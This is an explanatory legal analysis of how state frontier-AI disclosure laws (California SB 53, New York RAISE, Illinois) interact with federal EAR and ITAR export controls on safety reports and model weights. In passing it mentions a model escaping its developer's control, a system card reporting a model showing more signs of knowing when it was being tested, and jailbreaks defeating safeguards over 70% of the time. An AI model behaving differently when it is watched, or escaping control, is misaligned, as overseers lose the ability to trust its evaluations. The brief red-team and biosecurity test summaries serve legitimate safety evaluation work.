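# State AI disclosure laws and federal export controls on AI models

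## What do state disclosure laws and federal export controls each require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents and report certain dangers to state officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Its start date is 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers post the documents on their own websites, where anyone can read them, including people in China.

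The federal Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict the transfer of some technical information to other countries, and even to foreign nationals who live and work in the United States. A company that trains a large model in San Francisco has to obey both the EAR and California's disclosure law. If its safety report contained information that the EAR control, California law would still require the report, but the company might need a federal licence before anyone abroad could see it. Whether obeying the state law would break the federal one depends largely on how the EAR define "technology", "required", "export" and "release". These definitions are narrower than ordinary usage in some places and wider in others.

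### The federal rules, in the order a lawyer applies them

The EAR are parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They mainly cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Secretary of Commerce this authority, which the Secretary delegates to BIS, according to a 2024 BIS rule.

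The statute and the regulations differ in scope. Part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, expressly covers only how far BIS has used its legal authority and does not define the limits of that authority. So even if the current rules do not cover a type of document, Congress may still have given BIS the authority to regulate it.

The rules impose no duties unless an item is "subject to the EAR", so a lawyer checks that first. The category starts with everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now, and "items" include information as well as goods. Part 734 then lists exceptions. Some cover items that other agencies regulate, such as nuclear technology under the Department of Energy. Others cover information that is already open in some way: the contents of patents, teaching in a university's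 catalogue courses, the results of fundamental research, "non-proprietary system descriptions", and "published" information, which roughly means information the public can get without restrictions on passing it on.

A note in the EAR also excludes information that does not meet the regulations' definition of technology, with a narrow exception for the anti-boycott rules. In part 772, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information necessary to develop, make or use an item, or to install, run, maintain, repair or refurbish it. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a table, a manual, a conversation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. A statement that a model appeared in March and handles forty languages would not help anyone build or run anything, but a full account of how its engineers trained it might.

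If the item is subject to the EAR, the lawyer looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 9E610, which covers technology for certain military aircraft. The first digit gives the broad category and the letter gives the kind of item, with D for software and E for technology. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99. An unlisted item may be listed later, and BIS can place it in a temporary series of ECCNs while deciding on a permanent classification. BIS created an entry for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091, in its January 2025 AI diffusion rule.

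Most entries for technology cover only the technology "required" for the listed product, which BIS defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, the list controls product X only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer using production technologies A, B and C can reach only 399 megahertz, but adding D and E brings the product to the controlled level. Only D and E are therefore "required", even though the manufacturer also needs A, B and C to make the controlled product.

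Know-how that only enables a manufacturer to make the uncontrolled product falls outside the entry, however valuable it is. But D and E can count as required even if other products share them, so a company cannot remove a technology from control merely by finding a harmless use for it. The controlled characteristic does not have to be a number. For the aircraft just mentioned, it is that they were designed "for military use", and any technology peculiar to that purpose qualifies, whether or not it is significant.

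Under part 734, an export includes a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", even by email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly someone who is not a citizen, permanent resident, refugee or other protected individual. The release is treated as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads a controlled design document in Palo Alto, the employer has exported the document's contents to India.

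Under federal export controls, a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item, visually or otherwise, in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. A foreign visitor who walks past a rack of servers and learns nothing about how to build them has not received a release, because seeing the servers revealed no technology or source code.

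Transferring technology from one person in the United States to another is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. A company also does not export unclassified technology by sending or storing it abroad with end-to-end encryption, provided that the encryption meets federal standards, no third party gets the means of decryption, and the company does not deliberately store the data in a country on the restricted list known as Country Group D:5. It is harder to determine whether posting a document on a public website counts as an export.

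The lawyer then asks whether the export needs a licence. Under part 734, being subject to the EAR does not by itself create a licence requirement; another provision must impose one. Whether a licence is required usually depends on the reasons for control attached to the ECCN, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A licence exception may then lift the requirement. EAR99 items can usually be exported without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to listed companies or for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. BIS can also notify a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports, in what practitioners call an is-informed letter, so the published list does not cover every licence requirement.

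Under the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully violates ECRA or the rules under it faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. A civil penalty applies even if the violation was not wilful. Congress set it at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the $300,000 figure as $374,474 per violation after inflation. That 2025 amount still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). BIS can also revoke a violator's licences and bar the violator from exporting controlled items, which may well matter more than the fine to a company that sells worldwide.

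### Military export rules and official secrets

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, are the military counterpart of the EAR and cover weapons and other articles on the US Munitions List. The ITAR use the term "technical data" where the EAR use "technology", but the two sets of rules are otherwise very similar. The ITAR definition of an export, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, likewise includes a release to a foreign person in the United States. BIS revised its definitions of technology, required, published, export and release in the Federal Register (2016) partly to bring them into line with ITAR terms. Items that the State Department controls exclusively are outside the EAR, so a lawyer has to determine which regime applies before using either set of terms. For an ordinary commercial AI model, the EAR are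 the natural place to look.

Export control also differs from secrecy classification. The government classifies information by deciding that it is secret and marking it, and people need a clearance to see it. The EAR cover a great deal of unclassified information, including work that a private company has funded itself and never shown to any official. Nobody marks this information as controlled, so the company has to work out for itself whether its files contain controlled technology, and it may get this wrong in good faith. Export lawyers also use "classification" in a different sense, to mean matching an item to its ECCN.

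### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, certain grave acts by the model, such as cyberattacks, without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

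The table lists the disclosure duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential filings.

| Document | Contents | Who must produce it | Who sees it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | How the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, reduces risk, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, handles incidents and manages its own internal use of models | Large frontier developers | The public | Standing duty; yearly review; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
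| Transparency report: basic facts | Developer's website, a means of contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use | All frontier developers | The public | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, other steps under the framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Same as for the basic facts |
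| Summary of internal-use assessments | Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident report | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, whether internal use was involved | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public records requests | Within 15 days of discovery |
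| Urgent warning | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The disclosures in the first three rows are public and those in the last three are not, and the two groups raise different export questions. Anyone in any country can read a framework or a transparency report. An incident report goes to California officials, and the disclosure law exempts it from the state's public records act. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing risks to trade secrets and national security, among other factors. Separately, a developer may not stop employees who work on the risk of critical incidents from reporting serious safety concerns,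 or violations of the disclosure law, to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

The public documents need not contain much technical detail. A framework describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics, and a transparency report summarizes assessments but need not include them in full. Neither document has to include source code, training data, the model's design or instructions for training it. A developer may meet the duty through a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that companies commonly issue with a new model, and the act encourages but does not require disclosure beyond the minimum. Technical detail that a company adds voluntarily may raise a problem under federal export controls, but state law does not require the company to publish it. The act also lets developers redact what they publish where federal law or national security makes that necessary.

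Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish or file required disclosures, or that violates its own framework, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. That maximum is higher than the basic federal maximum for civil fines. But unlike federal export controls, SB 53's disclosure rules carry no prison term or export ban, so a company's lawyers would consider the federal penalties more serious.

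### New York and Illinois

The Governor of New York signed an amendment to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same kinds of framework, transparency report and confidential summary as SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours. It also requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the framework's ten topics. SB 53 does not include the words "in detail", so the New York act could lead developers to publish more technical content.

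Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 and requires a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not delay the transparency report or the 72-hour incident reports. It gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and requires the developer to post the auditor's report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

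Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised, and the texts support this for the public documents they require. All three laws require the same ten framework topics and the same basic contents in a transparency report. An export problem with a document written for California would therefore probably recur in the other two states.

### Do any of these laws require publication of model weights?

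Model weights are the learned numbers inside an AI model that determine its outputs, and a frontier model has an enormous number of them. They deserve separate treatment from safety reports, which describe a model, because anyone with a copy of the weights has, for most practical purposes, the model itself. They can run it on their own computers and alter it without the developer's permission or knowledge.

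All three statutes define "model weight" in almost identical words. The developer's framework must cover its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. Theft of weights, or tampering with them, is a reportable critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. The statutes do not list the weights among the things a developer must publish.

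Some companies release model weights for anyone to download. The state laws cover these open-weight models too, because making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it, which triggers a transparency report. But the laws don't require companies to release weights, so a closed-weight developer, which keeps its weights private, can comply fully without making them public.

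The office that administers New York's RAISE Act may consider further "reporting or publication requirements" by regulation where these would serve safety and transparency. The statute's examples are information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office. They do not include model weights, and a regulation that forced companies to publish unreleased weights would be hard to reconcile with the act's requirement that large developers explain how they keep those weights secure.

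## Does publishing a document online count as an export?

Posting a document on a public website generally does not require an export licence, even if the document contains technology that the EAR would otherwise control. Posting does send the document abroad, because people in other countries can download it, and the EAR's definition of an export covers transmission "in any manner". But the EAR do not apply to "published" information, and in BIS's view this exclusion covers both publishing the information and anything people do with it afterwards. The exclusion has two exceptions, neither of which concerns AI. The military export rules are less permissive.

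### What counts as published

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR lists several kinds of information that fall outside the rules, and section 734.7 defines one of them, published technology and software. In the text in force in August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software is published if it is unclassified and "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Five examples follow:

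- subscriptions open to anyone who wants the information;
- libraries and other collections that the public can use and take copies from;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on internet sites available to the public;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to co-authors, editors or reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of open conferences, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

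The words "such as" introduce the list, so other ways of reaching the public can also qualify. A framework or transparency report that a developer posts on its website under SB 53 fits the fourth example if anyone can open the page.

"Unclassified" refers to government secrecy, so a company's "confidential" stamp doesn't make a document classified. However, a document the company keeps to itself is not available to the public.

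The condition about further dissemination means readers must be free to pass the information on. A developer that showed its report only to customers who had signed a non-disclosure agreement would not meet this condition. Copyright does not count as a restriction, according to the questions and answers in BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), so a report marked "all rights reserved" can still count as published.

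BIS has also applied this condition to libraries, conferences and factory tours. A library may control entry for security reasons and still be open to the public. A doctoral thesis that readers cannot readily get from the university library is unpublished, and its author may need a licence to send a copy abroad. An invitation-only conference counts as open if the organisers choose attendees for their scientific competence and let them take notes, but not if they ban note-taking altogether. What visitors learn on a factory tour may count as published if the company admits everyone, including its competitors, and keeps any fee in line with its costs. By analogy, a safety report behind a free registration form probably counts as published if anyone can register, while a report on a portal for approved customers probably does not.

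### Information that is secret until the developer posts it

The definition covers information that "has been made available", so any controlled technology in a developer's report is still subject to the EAR until the developer posts the report. A strict reader could therefore argue that posting the report is itself an export of controlled technology and needs a licence, and that the exclusion covers only what people do with the report afterwards.

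BIS reads the EAR's exclusion for public technology as covering the act of publication itself. In 2016 it answered a question from a researcher who wanted to send a journal abroad a paper on a subject for which the EAR require a licence to every country except Canada. BIS says the researcher needs no licence, wherever they work, because the EAR exclude both technology that is already public and technology "made public by the transaction in question". Another answer concerns a scientist at a government-owned research centre whose results do not qualify for the separate exclusion for fundamental research. The scientist would need a licence or a licence exception to share them with foreign nationals, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public".

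The wording of section 734.7 supports BIS's position. Its fifth example covers a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign editor before publication. It would be strange to let the author send the manuscript abroad without a licence but require one when the journal prints it. Requiring a licence for first publication would also make the exclusion nearly useless, since a website's readers may live anywhere and the developer would need permission for almost every country.

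Older versions of the rules were more explicit about future publication. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the exclusion covered technology and software that "are already published or will be published". The current definition omits the words about the future, which someone might use to argue for a narrower reading. But when BIS proposed the new definition, it described the change as a simpler structure with the same scope. The answer about technology made public by the transaction also used to be part of the regulations, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included the questions and answers as a supplement to part 734. It is now only guidance on BIS's website.

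BIS heard objections before it adopted the definition in 2016. One commenter said that a company could apparently free controlled technology from the EAR just by publishing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the definition set no minimum time for the post to stay up. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the wording, confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR, and added no minimum audience or duration. A company would still be taking a risk if it put a file on an unlisted page for ten minutes just so that it could then email the file to a customer in China, because BIS could argue that the company never made the file available to the public. A report that stays on a developer's main website for months does not carry this risk.

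A developer can rely less on BIS guidance than on a regulation, because BIS could change its guidance without formally amending a regulation and has acknowledged that guidance ranks below the rules. For example, BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), which deal with firearms, carry a notice that they are not meant to replace the regulations. But the guidance on publishing has been consistent for many years, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company wilfully broke the law by doing what BIS had told the public it could do.

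The 2016 definition does not address people who post information that belongs to somebody else. When a commenter pointed this out, BIS agreed and replied that other laws cover such cases. A developer usually owns what it puts in a safety report, but an outside evaluator or supplier may have provided some of the detail under a contract that forbids publication. Publishing that detail would breach the contract even if export controls allowed it.

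### The same paragraph emailed, shown and posted

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is drafting a safety report. One paragraph contains unpublished technical detail, and the EAR require a licence to send it to any country except Canada, as in BIS's example. The paragraph did not come from fundamental research, and no licence exception applies.

| What the developer does | Status under the EAR | Licence needed? |
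|---|---|---|
| Emails the paragraph to a German colleague in Berlin | Export to Germany | Yes |
| Shows it to an Indian employee in San Francisco who has a work visa | Deemed export to India | Yes |
| Posts it on a public website that anyone can read and share | Published, so outside the EAR | No |

The first two acts each reach one person, whom the developer knows and may have good reason to trust. Only the third needs no licence, even though it reaches everyone, including the adversaries the controls may be meant to keep the paragraph from. The EAR control transfers of information that is not generally available, and a licence requirement would accomplish very little once anyone can get the information. BIS similarly says that controls cannot restrict access to patented technology, since anyone can get it from the public record and pass it on.

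Small changes in the facts would change the first two results. If the employee in San Francisco were Canadian, or an Indian citizen with a green card, the developer would need no licence. If the colleague in Berlin were a US citizen and the email met the conditions for end-to-end encryption, the developer would not have exported anything. BIS gives a similar example about a company's American employee in Britain, and adds that letting a British employee read the same material requires the same authorisation as an export to Britain. The developer also has not released anything to an employee who has permission to open the folder but never opens it.

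After the developer posts the paragraph, it can email the posted text to Berlin and discuss it with the Indian employee without a licence. But posting the paragraph does not excuse an email the developer sent the week before, when the paragraph was still subject to the EAR.

For many developers, then, the risk comes from preparing the report. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that AI companies often use foreign specialists when testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They conclude that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally would not count as published, so sharing controlled results with a foreign specialist can be a deemed export. They add that some of these transfers need no licence for allied countries, but that authorisation, when required, can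 take a month or more, while competitive pressure pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks.

The exclusion for fundamental research can apply to results before they are published. The EAR define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The research does not have to take place at a university. In one of its answers, BIS considers a scientist in a company's basic-research laboratory whose employer has already cleared the results for release. If the scientist is free to publish all the results and intends to, the results are not subject to the EAR, and the scientist can discuss them with a visiting colleague from Vietnam.

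A developer might make the same argument about the parts of a safety report that it has cleared for release, but it would be harder to make than in the laboratory scientist's case. BIS gives proprietary research as an example of research that does not qualify, and a company testing a commercial model usually decides for itself which methods and results to keep secret. Even if the argument succeeds, any part the developer keeps secret remains subject to the EAR. When researchers remove material from a paper because of security concerns, BIS treats that material, but not the rest of the paper, as subject to the EAR. A developer that redacts a paragraph from its public report must therefore still keep the full version from foreign employees if the paragraph contains technology that needs a licence for their countries.

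### Two exceptions, for encryption and firearms

Some software and technology stays subject to the EAR even after publication. The older exception covers encryption software under ECCN 5D002. This software remains subject to the rules unless it is publicly available object code (the form a computer runs) and the matching source code (the form programmers write) meets conditions elsewhere in the EAR. Under a related note, which BIS left unchanged in 2016, a printed book of encryption source code is outside the rules, but the same code in electronic form is not.

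The newer exception covers files for making guns. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), section 734.7 had only the encryption exception. BIS added the second in January 2020, in a rule that brought many firearms under the EAR after the President decided they no longer needed control as munitions. The exception applies to software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, when someone posts it online in an electronic format ready for a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. It does not cover general information about how guns work.

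BIS created the firearm exception by amending its own regulations, so it could add a third exception for AI in the same way, without a new act of Congress, although a rule against publishing some kinds of information would face a free-speech challenge in court. The two existing exceptions are narrow and mainly target files that a machine can use with little further work by the person who downloads them. Model weights resemble such files because loading them into standard software produces a working model. A safety report is much more like an article about guns, and an exception that covered it would go well beyond the existing ones.

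BIS has not taken either step. The August 2026 text contains no exception for weights or for documents about AI. BIS issued a large new rule in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes it as controls on remote access to advanced chips and on semiconductor design and manufacturing.

### Why the military rules are stricter

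The ITAR have a similar but narrower exclusion for information in the "public domain". According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, it depends on specific listed channels, such as sales in bookshops, public libraries and certain university research. The EAR exclusion includes public websites, so information that qualifies under the EAR may not qualify under the ITAR.

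The ITAR list does include unlimited distribution to the public in any form, but only after the government department responsible for the subject approves it. A company that posts military technical data without approval may therefore have made an unauthorised export, and it cannot defend itself by saying that the data are now public. In 2015 the State Department proposed to state explicitly that information released without authorisation does not enter the public domain. Thirty commenters told BIS that they opposed this provision. BIS replied that their concern was about the ITAR and outside the scope of its own rule, and it put no such provision in the EAR. The State Department left its definition of public domain for a later rule, so the proposal did not settle how far the ITAR restrict a first publication.

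Most of a safety report about a commercial model has nothing to do with the ITAR, but tests of whether the model could help someone make weapons are a likely exception. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the ITAR cover biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, and related technical data. They add that even an informal discussion with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might need authorisation. If the ITAR cover a detail in a developer's draft, the EAR's exclusion for published information does not protect the developer.

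### Open-weight models

The exclusion covers both published software and published technology, so it can apply to model weights whether they count as software or technology. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications policy, describes widely available weights as open to the public because users can download them from the internet or get them by other means. This description is close to the fourth example in section 734.7. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore needs no licence under the current EAR, and neither does a person who later sends a copy to another country.

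Many developers release open weights under a licence that limits how the model may be used, for example by banning its use to develop weapons. Such a limit does not stop anyone from passing the weights on, so it probably does not affect whether the release fits the definition. A release fits less well if the developer approves each download individually or forbids users to share copies. BIS's answer that copyright is not a restriction would help such a developer a little, but BIS has not dealt with contracts that go beyond copyright by forbidding all sharing.

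When the public can use a closed-weight model through a website, users never receive the weights, so the developer has not published them. Making the model available does not by itself publish its answers either. Just Security argues that each response to a prompt is individual content for a specific recipient, not the broad public distribution that the exclusion requires. An answer that repeats a public textbook would still be outside the EAR, because the textbook is already published, but an answer containing new controlled technology might not be.

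BIS took the same approach to open weights in its January 2025 diffusion rule. The rule controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but did not cover models with widely available weights, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication. BIS gave a policy reason in a Federal Register passage that *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes, writing that the benefits of letting developers publish open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

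The practical difficulty begins only after publication, so it gives BIS no reason to avoid requiring a licence beforehand. BIS's own reason depends on a balance that could change as models become more capable, and the word "currently" suggests that BIS knew this. To require a licence, BIS would probably have to amend section 734.7, as it did for firearm files. An is-informed letter to one company might not be enough, because BIS itself reads the EAR as not covering a transaction that makes technology public. Still, few companies would want to test that argument by posting the weights anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, so a licence requirement would also raise a constitutional question.

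The Trump administration has shown little interest in restricting open weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Another government could treat the same open-weight release differently. BIS's definition of "published" is substantially the same as those of the four main groups of countries that coordinate their export controls, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. But SIPRI's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models* describes how such multilateral standards apply to AI models as open to interpretation.

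Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The published exclusion has much the same effect in law, since BIS cannot use the EAR to control the weights after release. The EAR still apply before release, so a developer that sends unreleased weights to a partner abroad is exporting them, even if it plans to publish them the following week. Whether it needs a licence depends on whether BIS controls the weights at the time. BIS can also regulate things that people need in order to use a published model, above all advanced chips, which the published exclusion does not cover.

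## What in a safety report could be controlled technology?

Most of what developers put in a safety report is not controlled technology, because nobody could use it to make anything on the Commerce Control List. The main exceptions are a model's answers to questions about weapons, and unpublished detail about hacking tools or chip design. State law does not require developers to publish either, but employees and outside testers may handle both while preparing the report.

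Technology is usually controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item, according to a rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. A lawyer reading a safety report therefore asks which listed item its contents would help someone make. The listed items that matter are the chips the model runs on and things the model might help a user produce, such as a toxin. The model itself is seldom the relevant item, since BIS has withdrawn 4E091, its entry for model weights. An account of how a developer trained a model is usually EAR99 at most.

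BIS could still require a licence for unlisted technology by sending an is-informed letter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an AI model that BIS fears someone abroad will use to develop a missile. Such a letter depends on who will receive the item and how they will use it, so it suits a private transfer better than a public report.

### Thresholds, procedures and scores

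A framework's thresholds specify how capable a model must become before the developer takes further precautions. For example, a developer might set one at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. That description identifies a danger without explaining how to cause it. A reader also wouldn't learn how to make anything from how often the developer runs its tests or who approves a release.

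Descriptions of test methods are usually harmless too. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues summarise the biology tests that Anthropic has described, but nobody could do laboratory work from that summary. In these tests, evaluators set multi-step tasks in which the model designs a pathogen sequence and drafts matching laboratory protocols. They also ask short questions about biological weapons, hold long conversations about weapon design, and have the model engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

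The test materials need more care, because a prompt can contain technology as well as elicit it. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian researcher who designs prompts to elicit instructions for making ricin, which the EAR might control. An answer key may contain even more technology if specialists drew on unpublished laboratory experience to write it. Using a harmless stand-in does not entirely solve the problem, since technology can be "required" for a listed pathogen even if it works equally well for an unlisted one. Developers also have a separate reason to keep test questions private, because later models might learn the answers from the internet and the test would lose its value.

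A score is much safer to publish. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, for example, discusses models' aggregate scores on biology tasks. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their providers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky tasks, but frontier models are still improving on the tasks they do answer. A reader can learn this about the models without learning how to grow a virus. Other results in system cards have nothing to do with weapons. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when someone was testing it.

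A score can still cause legal trouble for the developer that publishes it. Just Security argues that when a foreign user gets controlled information out of a closed-weight model, the developer is probably the exporter, even if the user used a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. On that view, a score showing that a public model reliably gives new, working instructions for a listed toxin is evidence that the developer may be exporting without a licence. The score itself would remain outside the EAR, but a cautious lawyer might want the developer to describe it vaguely.

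### Sample answers about biology and chemistry

The most relevant entry in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, in the August 2026 text, is ECCN 1E001. It covers technology for the development or production of many materials, including listed pathogens and toxins, some genetic elements, and chemicals from which people can make chemical weapons. Narrower entries cover:

- facilities for producing those chemicals (1E350);
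- the disposal of listed chemicals and organisms (1E351);
- the production of certain toxic chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts (1E355);
- some military items (1E607).

The terms "development" and "production" exclude a lot of information, such as a model's explanation of how a toxin harms the body or how doctors treat a disease, because it does not help anyone make the toxin or grow the organism. Unpublished growing conditions for a listed pathogen might help someone grow it. The disposal entry can cover an unpublished method of destroying listed material, even though the method's purpose is safety.

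Just Security points out that the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by what people need it for, so the same rules apply whether an engineer or a model produced it. A lawyer cannot assume that a model's answer is already published, because a model can combine facts from many sources into guidance that no single source contains. Checking this can take an expert hours.

Whether a controlled answer needs a licence depends partly on the recipient's country. Certain biological technology can be sent without a licence to members of the Australia Group, countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* lists Germany, India and Mexico as members, but not China or Brazil. Two toxins and their genetic elements fall under a stricter control. The ITAR are stricter still. They exempt some transfers to Canada, Britain and Australia,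 but Bloomfield and colleagues explain that these exemptions exclude controlled information about biological agents.

The EAR also forbid American testers, anywhere in the world, to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that a good-faith safety test should not count, but BIS had given no explicit guidance when they wrote in December 2025. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had already asked the White House to have BIS and the State Department either give companies a general authorisation for exports in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety work or confirm that they need none. His request covered testing with "vetted personnel" but not publishing the results.

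### What the Law Reform Institute found

The Law Reform Institute, a US organisation that works on AI policy and export controls, tested whether public models produce controlled information. It asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of item on the US Munitions List, which the ITAR cover. It worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. Every model produced information that would likely count as military technical data in at least one category.

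Just Security presents the result as a proof of concept. The testers did not measure the models' abilities comprehensively, and the items were not designed to check whether the answers were accurate. The institute has not named the categories, to avoid showing people how to get around the ITAR, but this makes the test hard for others to repeat. "Likely" is an expert's judgement, not a State Department ruling. The institute campaigns for the government to rethink how export controls apply to model outputs, so it has an interest in the finding.

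The plain questions probably understate what a determined user could obtain. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70% of the time. The test concerned the ITAR, so it does not directly measure how often models produce technology that the EAR control. The Commerce Control List also covers many civilian technologies, so a similar result would not be surprising.

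The institute could safely publish its finding that "every model produced such information in at least one category" because the finding describes the models and contains no information about how to build a weapon. The transcripts behind it would contain the technical data itself, so sending them to a foreign colleague could be an unauthorised export. A developer can likewise publish a model's score in its safety report and withhold the transcripts.

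### One biology result in three versions

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help a novice produce a pathogen covered by ECCN 1E001, and a specialist marks the model's answers. The developer could report the result as a summary, a detailed breakdown or a full transcript.

According to the summary, the model answered 34 of 50 questions correctly, which was above the developer's threshold, and the developer added safeguards before release. None of this information is needed to produce the pathogen, so it is not technology and the lawyer does not need to analyze it further. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries like this.

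The breakdown also names the stages of the laboratory work, describes how the model planned well but often failed when an experiment went wrong, and paraphrases one answer that the specialist had to correct. If the stages appear in a public textbook, they are already published, and the model's strengths and weaknesses are facts about the model, so only the corrected answer remains to be classified. If the report mentions only that the model overlooked contamination, a reader gains nothing usable. But if it gives an unpublished condition on which successful production depends, that sentence could be "required" technology under 1E001. The developer could delete the sentence without weakening the finding.

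The transcript contains the questions, the model's full instructions and the specialist's corrections. Much of it may be public knowledge, but a lawyer would have to treat all of it as potentially controlled until an expert had checked it line by line. If the model's instructions are full of errors, the transcript might contain little technology, because instructions that do not work are hardly "necessary" for producing anything. The specialist's corrections could supply the missing steps, so a transcript that includes them is more likely to fall under 1E001 than one that does not.

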